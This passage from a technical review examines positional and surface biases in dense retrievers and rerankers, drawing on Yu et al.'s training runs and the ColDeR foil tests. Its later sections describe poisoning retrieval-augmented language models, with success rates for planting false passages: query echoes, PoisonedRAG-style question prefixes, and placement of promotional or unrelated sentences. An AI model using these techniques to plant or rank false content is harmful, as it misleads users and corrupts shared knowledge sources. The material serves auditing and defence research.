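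MS MARCO is a plausible source of the preference because its relevant passages usually start early in the document, as Boytsov and colleagues found. Coelho and colleagues put the median start at character 746 in a sample of 75,000 training documents. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) found in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* that answers within MS MARCO's short passages are also strongly concentrated near the start. Cutting documents into passages therefore doesn't remove the skew from the training data.

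Some of this skew may come from how people labelled the data. MS MARCO's annotators saw a question with ten passages and may have settled on those that answered it quickly. SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about a passage they already had, and its answers are spread much more evenly. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), annotators judged snippets of long documents in random order. They still marked earlier snippets as relevant more often, but the skew was not very strong, and a good deal of relevant text came later. The 83.8% that Boytsov and colleagues report comes from the same annotations but seems to show a stronger skew, perhaps partly because documents of under 477 tokens can only raise the figure.

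Hofstätter and colleagues also tried to remove the skew by cutting each passage at a random word and swapping the two parts, which spread the answers almost evenly. Three rerankers trained on the original passages did substantially worse when tested on the rearranged ones. One of them compares first-token vectors by dot product, as a dense retriever does. In another, a small transformer trained on the original MS MARCO passages, two occurrences of a word were on average 0.176 less similar at different positions than at the same position. Training on rearranged passages cut this difference to 0.021. The model had apparently learned to attach position information to each word because doing so helped it on the training data.

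### Thirty-two retrievers from eight base models

If training data determines the direction of the bias, data with a different skew should produce a different bias. Yu and colleagues tested this with eight base models that had not been trained as retrievers. Four are encoders that read in both directions, and four are text generators with causal attention. The models also differ in pooling and position encoding, and one, TinyLlama-NoPE, has no position encoding.

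The training documents came from English Wikipedia and were 256 to 8,192 characters long. Yu and colleagues divided each document into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write a question for each part that only that part could answer. Three rerankers then scored each question against each part separately. Yu and colleagues kept a question only if every reranker scored the intended part at least 0.3 higher than either of the other two.

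This filter kept 481,236 of about 2.9 million questions. A language model that wasn't told the intended part checked some of the questions. It found the answer in the intended part and nowhere else for 90.4% of the kept questions it checked, compared with 51.4% of those for which some reranker had preferred another part.

About 70% of the questions that passed the filter concerned the beginning of a document, and only 13% concerned the middle. The opening of a Wikipedia article names its subject, which probably makes questions about the opening easier to match. Anyone who generated and filtered training questions this way would end up with data skewed toward early text by accident.

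Yu and colleagues avoided this by drawing equally from each range of document length. They trained each base model in four separate runs, using questions about only the beginning, middle or end of a document, or about all three in equal numbers. There were 32 runs in total, each with about 40,900 examples. All other training settings were the same across each model's four runs.

In all eight models, the positional bias matched where the evidence appeared in the training data. On SQuAD-PosQ questions whose answers start in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG@10 of 0.672 after begin-training and 0.415 after end-training. For answers starting beyond character 500, it scored 0.407 after begin-training and 0.702 after end-training. ModernBERT-large, an encoder, showed the same pattern on the longer texts of FineWeb-PosQ, scoring 0.447 after begin-training and 0.743 after end-training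 when the evidence was at the end.

Balanced training gave every model its lowest PSI. The table shows the results on SQuAD-PosQ. In the table, "skewed" refers to the three runs that used questions about only one part of the document.

| Base model | Attention | Pooling | Highest PSI, skewed | PSI, balanced | Best mean nDCG@10, skewed | Mean nDCG@10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both directions | first token | 0.533 | 0.136 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
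| Longformer-base | both directions | mean | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| ModernBERT-base | both directions | first token | 0.433 | 0.088 | 0.520 | 0.516 |
| ModernBERT-large | both directions | first token | 0.348 | 0.082 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| GPT-2-medium | causal | last token | 0.592 | 0.080 | 0.287 | 0.283 |
| BLOOM-560M | causal | last token | 0.536 | 0.080 | 0.447 | 0.465 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | causal | last token | 0.561 | 0.132 | 0.455 | 0.462 |
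| Qwen3-0.6B | causal | last token | 0.409 | 0.068 | 0.626 | 0.655 |

GPT-2-medium's PSI was 0.592 after begin-training and 0.080 after balanced training. Five of the eight models had their highest average quality on this benchmark with balanced training, and the other three were within 0.007 of their best skewed run.

Yu and colleagues tested whether pooling mattered by repeating the four kinds of training on ModernBERT-base with first-token, mean, maximum and last-token pooling (maximum pooling keeps the largest value across tokens in each dimension of the vector). The pooling rule changed how well the model retrieved, but the preferred position still followed the training data. The experiment used only one encoder, but it is better evidence than comparisons between finished models that differ in many other ways.

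The effect extends to a language model's answers. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the top five passages from different versions of the Qwen3-0.6B retriever and scored its answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. With the begin-trained retriever, the model scored 64.9 when the correct answer was in the first 100 characters of a passage and 43.2 when it was beyond character 500. With the balanced retriever, the scores were 63.5 and 60.1.

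### What balanced training costs

Balanced training scored lower than begin-training on two ordinary benchmarks that have most of their evidence near the beginning. These are FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine several articles. Averaged over the eight models, begin-training reached an nDCG@10 of 0.491 on FEVER and balanced training 0.357. On HotpotQA the scores were 0.338 and 0.284. SciFact's evidence is more spread out, and balanced training scored higher there, at 0.393 to 0.351.

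The loss varied widely. BERT-base lost almost half its FEVER score, falling from 0.432 to 0.225. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 0.657 to 0.577 on FEVER and lost almost nothing on HotpotQA (0.485 to 0.481).

A team that picks retrievers by such benchmarks will tend to pick one that favours early text. This preference helps users if they mostly ask about things that documents state in their opening lines, but it can also help people who edit passages to get them retrieved. Balanced training should reduce the advantage for people who edit passages this way, although Yu and colleagues did not test such training with planted passages.

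### Position as a shortcut

Yu and colleagues attribute their results to shortcut learning, in which a model lowers its training loss by using a feature that only correlates with the right answer. If every question in contrastive training is about the first third of its document, the encoder can do well by representing that third in the embedding and neglecting the rest. If the questions are spread evenly over the document, this strategy fails on two-thirds of them.

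One of the four predictions they derive from this account is that reversing the skew in the training data reverses the bias. The results for begin- and end-training support this, as does a test in which Yu and colleagues split PosIR documents into five parts and reversed their order. On questions about the original opening, moving that text to the end lowered the begin-trained ModernBERT-base's score from 0.435 to 0.187 and raised the end-trained version's score from 0.238 to 0.458.

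Removing the skew should also flatten performance across positions without lowering the average much. This held on the three position benchmarks, but scores fell on FEVER and HotpotQA, which shows that the average also depends on where a test set's evidence lies.

If this account is right, the preference should also be visible in the embeddings, before any ranking. Yu and colleagues moved the evidence to ten positions within MS MARCO documents and measured each version's similarity to the query. For ModernBERT-base, the gap in similarity between the best and worst positions was 0.0215 after begin-training and 0.0019 after balanced training.

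The last prediction is that training data override a conflicting tendency in the base model. Before training as a retriever, Qwen3-0.6B's document embeddings were about equally similar to each of the first nine tenths of a document, with a spike in similarity at the final tenth. BLOOM-560M and TinyLlama-NoPE had the same spike. Last-token pooling is the likely cause, since the words just before the final token can easily dominate its vector. Deleting the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's embedding by 0.102, while deleting the first third changed it by 0.014. After begin-training, deleting the last third changed the embedding by 0.029, and deleting the first third changed it by 0.257.

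The spike is also evidence against a simple reading of the theorem on causal attention, because these base models have causal attention and many layers, yet their embeddings emphasised the end of the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues' U-shaped profiles allow for a late peak, but they also suggest a rise at the beginning, which Qwen3-0.6B hardly showed before fine-tuning.

For training to produce a positional preference, the architecture still has to let the model tell positions apart. When Yu and colleagues fixed BERT-base's position vectors at zero, training on beginning- or end-focused data no longer produced a preference for either end, while nDCG@10 stayed between 0.39 and 0.47. TinyLlama-NoPE became biased without any position encoding, but its causal attention still provides positional information, because the tenth token can attend to ten tokens and the hundredth to a hundred.

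### How far the result carries

Yu and colleagues tested the Qwen3-0.6B retrievers, which they had trained only on English data, on 66,639 questions that people had written in Korean. The preferences persisted, with a PSI between 0.438 and 0.530 for the skewed versions and 0.167 for the balanced one. This is good evidence that the models had not simply learned GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, which might differ between questions about the beginning of a document and questions about the end.

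The preference for early text could also reflect the text's role rather than its position, since the opening of a Wikipedia article usually summarises the rest. An experiment with 15,000 question–evidence pairs tested the two separately by placing the same evidence at the beginning, middle and end of its document. Position explained 83% to 92% of the variation between average scores in the skewed versions of ModernBERT-base, and 0.1% in the balanced version. The two effects were less clearly separated in the begin-trained Qwen3-0.6B, where position explained 67% and the role of the text 28%.

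Training didn't fully override some models' tendencies. When the evidence was moved through MS MARCO documents, GPT-2-medium's similarity peaked at the last position after all three kinds of skewed training, while the end-trained BERT-base peaked at the sixth of ten positions. Truncation may partly explain the BERT-base result, because the model accepts only 512 tokens and so never processes the end of a long document, either in this test or in training. Both models' rankings on SQuAD-PosQ still followed their training data.

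The experiment differs from commercial practice in bigger ways. Yu and colleagues used no hard negatives, and adding them could either reduce or increase the bias. A wrong passage on the same subject often has a similar opening, which should force the encoder to use later text. But if an already biased retriever selects the hard negatives, its bias may carry over to the new encoder. The base models had at most 1.1 billion parameters and went through one short round of training, whereas companies train larger models in several rounds on far more data. The findings held up when Yu and colleagues redrew the training examples three times for two of the models, so chance in the sampling is not a serious concern.

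They also started from base models each time, so their results don't show whether a balanced round of training would remove the bias from a finished retriever such as bge-m3. Neither account readily explains why NV-Embed-v2 did better on late evidence in PosIR. Finding out would take a closer look at its training data or a controlled retraining.

### What an auditor can infer from a model's description

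An auditor who learns that a retriever was fine-tuned largely on MS MARCO or similar web data should expect it to favour early text, but can't tell from this how strongly. Yu and colleagues trained on questions about a single part of the text or on an even mix, and real training sets fall somewhere in between. Their results therefore don't establish how much bias to expect if, for example, 60% of the answers come early. If the training pairs are available, the auditor can mark where the answer starts in a few hundred of them and estimate the direction and size of the skew in the data.

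The pooling rule is a weaker clue. Last-token pooling is a reason to test the final sentences of a passage separately, particularly if the base model has had little training as a retriever. Mean pooling doesn't guarantee that all positions are treated evenly, as jina-v3 shows. The token limit is the only architectural fact that supports a firm conclusion, because text beyond it can't affect the embedding.

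The auditor still has to measure the direction and size of the bias on the model in use, because a published figure for the original model may no longer apply once a company has fine-tuned that model on its own data. About 41,000 examples were enough to determine which end of a document a base model favoured. The 32 training runs took about six hours in total on eight GPUs.

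## Testing whether surface matches outrank the answer

A dense retriever can rank a passage with early evidence above one with late evidence, though both answer the question. Ranking a passage without the answer above one that contains it is a worse error. Mohsen Fayyaz and three colleagues built the ColDeR benchmark for *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* to measure how often this happens and to identify which properties of a passage cause it.

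### Building pairs from a dataset of facts

ColDeR uses Re-DocRED, a dataset for training software to extract facts from text. Its annotators marked facts in Wikipedia articles as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation. The template for "educated at" turns this triple into a question about where Einstein was educated, and the tail entity is the answer.

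Re-DocRED also records which sentences support each fact. The researchers kept only questions for which a single sentence in the article gives the evidence and names both entities. Some of the article's other sentences name the head entity without the answer, and some name neither. By combining these three kinds of sentence, the researchers could make two passages of real text that differ mainly in one property. This only works if the annotations are nearly complete, since an unmarked mention of the answer could end up in a passage that is supposed to lack it. The older DocRED missed many facts, so they used the re-annotated version.

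Each test uses 250 queries and the paired t-statistic described earlier. Because the number of pairs is the same, t-values are comparable across tests, and dividing t by √250 (about 15.8) gives the mean difference in standard deviations. A t of 16 means a difference of about one standard deviation.

The main tests covered six retrievers released between 2021 and 2023. Five were trained on labelled queries and passages from MS MARCO, including two versions of Dragon, which did best on ordinary retrieval. The sixth, the original Contriever, was trained without labels.

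### Changing one property at a time

To test whether retrievers favour passages that contain the answer, Fayyaz and colleagues compared two passages that each open with a sentence naming the head entity and continue with the same neutral sentences. Only one of the opening sentences contains the answer. For a question about the sister city of Leonessa, an Italian town, one passage opens with the town's twinning with Gonesse in France and the other with its location. The two Dragon models favoured the passage with the answer most. The original Contriever tended to favour the passage without it, probably because it was trained on pairs of segments from the same document, which doesn't reward answering a question. The opening sentences also differ in wording and length, so the answer isn't quite the only difference between the passages.

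Moving the evidence away from the front lowered the scores in all six retrievers, though less in Dragon+ and RetroMAE.

The test of literal matching used entities with several names, such as "US" and "United States". The researchers replaced every mention of the head entity with either its shortest or its longest name. Both retrievers scored a passage higher when it used the same name as the query. For queries with the long name, the t-statistic was 21.05 for Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO and 21.04 for Dragon+. For queries with the short name, it was 14.37 and 16.62, respectively. The differences were between 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The two passages therefore tend to swap places when a user words the question differently, which gives an advantage to anyone who can guess the wording. Some preference for the exact name is reasonable, however, because different names often belong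 to different people.

The brevity test compares the evidence sentence alone with the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. The retrievers strongly favoured the sentence alone. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to pooling, which combines the evidence and the unrelated sentences into one vector, much as unrelated text lowered the cosine in the toy example. Another cause may be length collapse, which Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*. They found that the embeddings of longer texts tend to cluster together, and they link this to self-attention, which acts as a low-pass filter and smooths out differences. If long passages have similar embeddings, it's harder for any one of them to stand out for a particular query. A preference for short passages is a problem only when the short passage lacks the answer, which never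 happens in this test.

The repetition test compares two passages, each made by adding two sentences to the evidence. The added sentences name the head entity again in only one of the passages. The retrievers favoured that passage. Some of this preference may be for the subject matter, because sentences that name an entity are often more closely about it.

*Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reran these four bias tests before studying whether query rewriting reduces the biases. It used 200 pairs per test and replaced the original Contriever with ColBERT v2, a late-interaction model. The table gives the average magnitude of t over the six retrievers.

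| Property favoured | Mean size of t | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter passage | 15.57 | 1.10 |
| Same name as in the query | about 8.9 | 0.63 |
| Evidence at the beginning | 5.28 | 0.37 |
| Entity repeated | 5.17 | 0.37 |

The figure for names can be calculated from the other three and the overall mean of 8.72. Of the 24 combinations of retriever and property, 21 showed a statistically significant bias. The averages use absolute values of t, so a retriever with the opposite preference would raise them too.

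Position has a much smaller effect here than length. Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 failed retrievals using a method that splits a similarity score into the contributions of individual words. They noted a long document in 33 of the failures, a missing answer in 19, literal matching in 11 and position bias in two. The categories overlap, and evidence is more likely to come late in a long document, so the count for position bias is probably too low. Still, shortening a passage may raise its score more than moving a sentence to the top.

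### A short passage without the answer against a long one with it

The combined test uses several of these properties at once. One passage, which the paper calls a foil, begins with the head entity's name written twice, followed by a sentence that mentions the entity but not the answer. The other passage contains the evidence, with four sentences from an unrelated document before it and the same four after it.

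For one of the questions, who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the retrievers scored the foil higher than the answer passage. The foil has the game's title twice and then a sentence about its mixed reviews. The answer passage has the sentence that names Ubisoft as the publisher between two copies of the same sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

The next table shows how often each model scored the answer passage above the foil. Fayyaz and colleagues added ColBERT v2 and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever from 2025 trained for questions that require reasoning.

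| Model | Answer passage scored higher | Pairs out of 250 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | 1 | −34.58 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | 1 | −41.49 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.8% | 2 | −42.25 |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% | 2 | −36.53 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | 3 | −40.94 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% | 6 | −32.92 |
| ColBERT v2 | 7.6% | 19 | −20.96 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | 20 | −36.92 |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so all eight models systematically favoured the foil. For Dragon+, the mean difference was about 2.6 standard deviations, far larger than in the literal-match test. ColBERT v2 had the smallest t-statistic, probably because unrelated text affects MaxSim less. But the foil also contains the name, and late interaction helped in only a small share of pairs.

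These figures describe a worst case. The answer passage has nine sentences. The fifth contains the evidence, and the other eight are about something else. The foil is short, and everything in it is about the right entity. Even an encoder with no position bias would struggle here. In the toy model, a passage with one query-like sentence and eight unrelated ones has a cosine of only 0.124. The test changes length, position and subject matter at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. When both passages had the same length and the key sentence came first in each, the Dragon models did favour the answer.

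Real collections contain passages a little like the padded one. For example, a chunk of a news digest or meeting minutes may cover several subjects and answer a question in one sentence. But few chunks would consist of a single relevant sentence between two copies of the same unrelated text. Short passages that name an entity but contain little information about it, such as picture captions and product listings, are probably more common.

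The test also compares only two passages, while a live system ranks thousands or millions. To reach the top-k, a foil that beats the padded passage must also outscore the k-th passage, and a popular subject may have many better passages. The order of the two matters little if both reach the top-k, and not at all if neither does. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that enough biased documents could fill the whole top-k, but they tested only pairs. They had a suitable collection, made from Re-DocRED, with 105,925 passages and 7,170 queries. In ordinary searches of that collection, the six retrievers' recall in the top ten (the share of relevant passages they found) was between 0.53 and 0.63. Adding the foils to it and recording their ranks would have shown how often they reach the top-k.

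A more informative version of the test keeps the foil fixed and removes the answer passage's handicaps separately. An operator can move the evidence to the front, replace the unrelated sentences with others from the same article, and, in a third variant, keep only the evidence sentence. If the foil still outranks the evidence sentence alone, length and position can't be the reason. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) applies a related control to table retrieval. Part of its benchmark uses groups of sibling tables with roughly the same similarity to the query to test whether a table can answer it.

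### What the language model does with the winning passage

Fayyaz and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions, each with a single passage, and told them to answer from that passage. GPT-4o graded the answers. GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time with the padded answer passage, and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. The eight unrelated sentences that hurt the passage so much in retrieval therefore had little effect on the accuracy of the language models, which read the question and the passage together.

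With the foil, the models' accuracy fell to slightly below what they achieved with no passage. They could still answer some questions from memory, but sometimes replied that the document didn't provide the information. Such a foil lowers accuracy mostly by taking the place of a passage that contains the answer.

A passage with a false answer did more harm. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the correct answer in the evidence sentence with a plausible but wrong one, then added the altered sentence to the foil. In the example, the game's publisher becomes Electronic Arts. Five of the six retrievers scored this passage above the true one in all 250 pairs, and the original Contriever did so in 98.8% of them. The language models did worse with the false passage than with no passage, by 34% according to the paper's abstract.

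Surface bias only partly explains why the false passage ranks first. The passage also directly addresses the question, and nothing in the query indicates whether Ubisoft or Electronic Arts is correct. A retriever free of every bias in ColDeR could still rank it first because it is short and entirely on the subject. Fixing these biases would make it harder for an empty passage to rank first, but a fluent false passage would remain a problem for the language model and whoever controls the collection.

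The setup also assumes that the retriever passes on only one passage. If it passed on several, the language model might receive both the true answer and the false one and have to choose between them, which this experiment didn't test. Yu and colleagues' experiment with five retrieved passages is closer to a working system, although it contained no planted text. In that experiment, late evidence led to worse answers.

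### Evidence on newer embedding models

ReasonIR-8B is the only retriever from 2025 or later in either set of ColDeR results. The six retrievers Goyal and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a current model such as Qwen3-Embedding, but studies with other designs suggest the weakness persists.

*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses image captions as passages and short phrases naming an entity or event as queries. Encoders often failed to make these simple matches, whatever their training data or size, which suggests that a larger model alone won't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues describe a conflict between representing a text's overall meaning and keeping its small but important details. This conflict may help explain the results on padded passages in ColDeR, where the entity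 is a small detail in a text about something else.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested F2LLM-v2-80M, a small embedding model with last-token pooling. Each of the 8,327 test cases has an original text, a near-copy with one false detail, and a true rewrite in different words. In one case, the near-copy changes a magnesium surface to a beryllium one. The model embedded the near-copy closer to the original than it did the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

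The rewrites were at a disadvantage, however, because they averaged 574 words and the originals 116. About one in six rewrites exceeded the model's token limit and lost its ending. The gap in similarity was 0.119 for the quarter of rewrites that grew least and 0.217 for the quarter that grew most, so length explains part of the result. The test also compared texts only with each other, not with queries.

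Even so, if two embeddings of length 1 have a similarity of 0.992, their scores for any query embedding of length 1 can differ by at most about 0.13. Someone who plants a copy of a genuine passage with one fact changed can therefore expect it to score fairly close to the original, without knowing anything about the retriever.

Adeola also fine-tuned the model to place the true rewrites closer than the false copies. It then did so in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but the false copy was still closer in about 71%. After the training, the model also did worse on a separate test of finding the same text rewritten in other styles, where the share of correct results fell from 98.84% to 88.36%.

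## Copying the query into a passage, and where it is placed

Owners of websites used to repeat likely search words on a page to raise its rank in early web search engines, a practice called keyword stuffing, though simple filters often caught them (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026, *Led to Mislead*). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method against dense retrievers. The black-box form of its attack puts the target question in front of a false text.

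A query echo is the text of a query, or only its keywords, copied into a passage. It repeats more of the query than the literal matches in ColDeR, where a passage and a query shared an entity's name. An attacker who can't inspect or query the retriever can still expect an echo to raise a passage's score, because adding the query's own words makes the passage more similar to the query.

### An echo in front of a false answer

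When Zou and colleagues planted passages containing only the question, those passages filled the top five results, but the language model gave the attacker's answer to at most 6% of the questions. They therefore followed each question with a false text of about 30 words written by GPT-4.

The experiment used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Five texts were planted for each question, and the retriever, Contriever, returned five passages. The table shows the share of those returned passages that were planted.

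| Dataset | False text alone | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Copying the question into the false texts doubled the share on Natural Questions and more than doubled it on MS MARCO. The share of questions to which the language model gave the false answer also rose, from 69% to 97% on Natural Questions and from 57% to 91% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the false texts did well without the copied question. The false texts in all three datasets were about the right subject, so copying the question only had to raise passages that already scored well. Putting the question first or last made little difference, perhaps because the texts were only about 30 words long.

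Planting five texts per question also makes the attack look stronger than a single edit would. With five, Zou and colleagues got LLaMA-2-7B to give the false answer for 97% of questions from Natural Questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports 58% for one planted text that begins with the question.

### Echoes in unrelated text

Copying the query into a passage is less effective at raising its rank when the rest of the passage is unrelated to the query. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this on five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM judges, which are language models that grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. The queries came from TREC DL19 and DL20, two sets of MS MARCO queries with human relevance judgements.

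Tamber and Lin inserted the full query, its keywords (the query without words such as "the" and "of"), or an unrelated sentence into passages. They put the queries and keywords into random MS MARCO passages and into "scrambled" passages, which are random words strung together to the same length. They put the unrelated sentences into passages that the model already ranked first for the query. They made each insertion at the start, in the middle or at the end, and repeated the queries and keywords up to three times.

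In each trial the retriever ranked one edited passage against all 8.8 million in MS MARCO. Success at k is the share of trials in which the edited passage reached the top k. These are the results for BGE-base, a small open retriever, with the full query at the start:

| Copies of the query | Random passage, success at 1 | Random passage, success at 5 | Scrambled words, success at 1 | Scrambled words, success at 5 |
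|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Two | 9.3% | 28.5% | 28.2% | 61.6% |
| Three | 17.5% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 74.6% |

Inserting one copy of the query into a random passage almost never put the passage in the top five, but inserting three copies did so in more than 40% of trials. The toy model of the cosine suggests why the rise is so steep. MS MARCO passages average 58 words. If a passage of that length is unrelated to a six-word query and every word counts equally, one copy of the query gives a cosine of 0.10 and three copies give 0.30. That increase can lift many passages from well below the fifth-best score to above it.

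Oddly, copied queries worked better in nonsense than in real text. Tamber and Lin suggest that the copied words dominate a text more easily when it has no coherent context. The toy model supports a similar explanation, since unrelated text counts for less when its vectors point in many directions.

The other retrievers were about as vulnerable to three echoes. Success at 5 in random passages ranged from 34.0% for BGE-large to 46.8% for the fine-tuned version of E5. But the fine-tuned E5 scored 0.0% with one echo, so a test with only one would have made it look immune. The unsupervised E5, trained contrastively on web data but not fine-tuned on labelled queries, reached 18.4% with one echo. Larger models weren't reliably safer. With one echo in scrambled words, BGE-large was more vulnerable than the smaller BGE model (18.6% against 9.5%), and with three there was almost no difference.

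Copying the query into a passage helps much more when the passage already scored well. Tamber and Lin put one copy of the query at the start of passages that BGE-large had ranked fifth for that query, and 54.6% of them moved up to first place. The same edit never put a random passage first. This accounts for much of the gap between *PoisonedRAG*'s high success rates and the poor results from adding one copy of the query to unrelated text. It also means that a single copy is most useful to someone whose page is already relevant and who wants to outrank competitors.

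### Start, middle or end

The next table compares positions for a single insertion. The left side shows results for inserting the query into scrambled words, where success means that the scrambled text reaches the top five. The right side shows results for inserting an unrelated sentence into the model's top passage for the query, where success means that the passage stays in the top five. All figures are success at 5, in per cent. The first five models are retrievers and the last four are rerankers.

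| Model | Query at start | Query in middle | Query at end | Sentence at start | Sentence in middle | Sentence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 18.6 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 56.3 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 5.6 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 66.4 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| E5, unsupervised | 43.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 33.2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Arctic-base | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 56.1 | 77.7 | 83.9 |
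| MiniLM | 35.9 | 20.2 | 14.0 | 62.5 | 84.1 | 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 33.8 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 84.7 | 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 44.5 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 42.1 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 21.9 | 25.4 | 21.4 | 74.4 | 85.4 | 97.3 |

An echo usually works best at the start, and an unrelated sentence usually does least harm at the end. A preference for early text would produce both results. Suppose an encoder counts the first of four equally long sentences three times and the others once. The toy model then gives these cosines:

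| Edit | Inserted at start | Inserted at end | Either place, no position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query-like sentence added to three unrelated ones | 0.707 | 0.196 | 0.316 |
| One unrelated sentence added to three query-like ones | 0.707 | 0.981 | 0.949 |

A copy of the query at the start of a passage benefits from the extra weight the encoder gives to the opening, while an unrelated sentence there takes that weight away from the relevant text. An unrelated sentence at the end lowers the passage's score even less than it would with an unbiased encoder, because the relevant opening still gets triple weight.

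The evidence is stronger for the unrelated sentence than for the echo. All nine models did worst with the unrelated sentence at the start, and eight did best with it at the end. The echo worked best at the start in seven of the nine, and the fine-tuned E5 is barely an exception, since its results for the start and middle differ by only one percentage point. The pattern is weaker in random passages. BGE-base had a success rate of 1.6% with the echo at the start and 1.2% with it at the end, a difference of about two trials (the smallest non-zero rate in these results is 0.2%, or one trial in about 500).

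Early weighting alone can't explain the results for the unsupervised E5 and RankT5. When the query was copied into random passages instead of scrambled ones, the unsupervised E5 did about twice as well with the query at the end (37.3%) as at the start (18.4%). RankT5 did best with the query in the middle of either kind of passage, although it penalised an unrelated opening sentence like all the other models. An auditor who has measured a model's response to misplaced evidence should therefore still test copied queries separately.

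Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, considered an advertiser who wants to add a promotional sentence to a page without lowering its rank. They took five such sentences from Wikipedia edits that editors had rejected as promotional. For each of the 43 DL19 queries, they inserted the sentences into 100 documents, editing one document at a time and recording the change in that document's rank. They also inserted text from documents that human assessors had judged relevant to the query, so that the effects of promotional and relevant text could be compared. The table shows the average change in rank, where a minus sign means that the document lost places.

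| Model | Promotion before the document | Promotion after it | Relevant text before the document | Relevant text after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −17.0 | −17.0 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| ColBERT (late interaction) | −9.6 | −3.2 | +16.8 | +14.5 |
| monoT5 (reranker) | −12.9 | −4.6 | +18.1 | +15.9 |
| Contriever (dense retriever) | −12.3 | −4.4 | +17.1 | +12.4 |

For all three neural models, the promotional text lowered a document's rank about a third as much when it came last as when it came first. Relevant text raised the rank more when it came first, though the difference was smaller. BM25's rank changes are the same either way, which confirms that the differences for the neural models come from position. The averages probably understate the losses, because a document in 95th place out of 100 can drop only five places.

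Parry and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call attention bleed-through. When irrelevant text follows relevant text, the attention mechanism mixes some of the relevant content into it, so the irrelevant text lowers the document's rank less. To test this, they placed the promotion directly before or after the sentence most similar to the query. With Contriever, the document lost 8.7 places when the promotion came before the sentence and 4.8 when it came after. This is a large difference for a move past a single sentence, so order relative to the relevant text may matter as well as distance from the top. But the relevant sentence in MS MARCO is often near the start, so a promotion placed before it is often at or near the top, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

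Tailoring the promotion to the page reduced the penalty further. Parry and colleagues had GPT-3.5 work keywords from the document into the promotional sentence, which they put at the end. Contriever then ranked the document 3.1 places lower, and monoT5 ranked it 1.8 places lower. None of these promotional edits raised a document's rank on average. An advertiser or propagandist could use them to add a message to a page that already ranks well, but would need permission to edit that page or would have to plant a copy of it.

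A language model can also write the passage. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 100 words and put an unrelated sentence at the start, where it hurts ranking most. These passages reached BGE-base's top five in 55.7% of trials, compared with 34.2% for passages from the collection edited the same way, and the other four retrievers also ranked them in the top five more often. The generated passages may do better because they are more coherent and longer, so the unrelated sentence makes up less of the text. Adding a second unrelated sentence to passages from the collection cut BGE-base's figure to 16.1%.

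Bigdeli and colleagues report a steeper effect of position, but their comparison is less controlled. Sentences placed at the start lifted documents ranked 51–100 into the top ten in 72.9% of cases, compared with 22.4% for sentences in fifth position or later. A language model had optimised the sentences for this purpose, and the ranking model was a reranker. Each group includes only the documents for which that position worked best, so the two percentages describe different documents.

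### Rerankers and LLM judges

A single copy of the query affected rerankers more than most retrievers. With the copy at the start of a random passage, success at 5 was 36.9% for MiniLM, 26.6% for MonoT5-base, 25.6% for MonoT5-large and 8.5% for RankT5, compared with 4.3% or less for four of the five retrievers.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, though. The retrievers ranked the planted passage against the whole collection, while the rerankers ranked it against only 100 candidates from BM25. Random ordering would put it in the top five about 5% of the time in the reranker test, but almost never in the full collection of 8.8 million passages. The reranker figures also apply only if the planted passage reaches the shortlist. BM25 would probably include it because it contains every word of the query, but a dense first-stage retriever might not.

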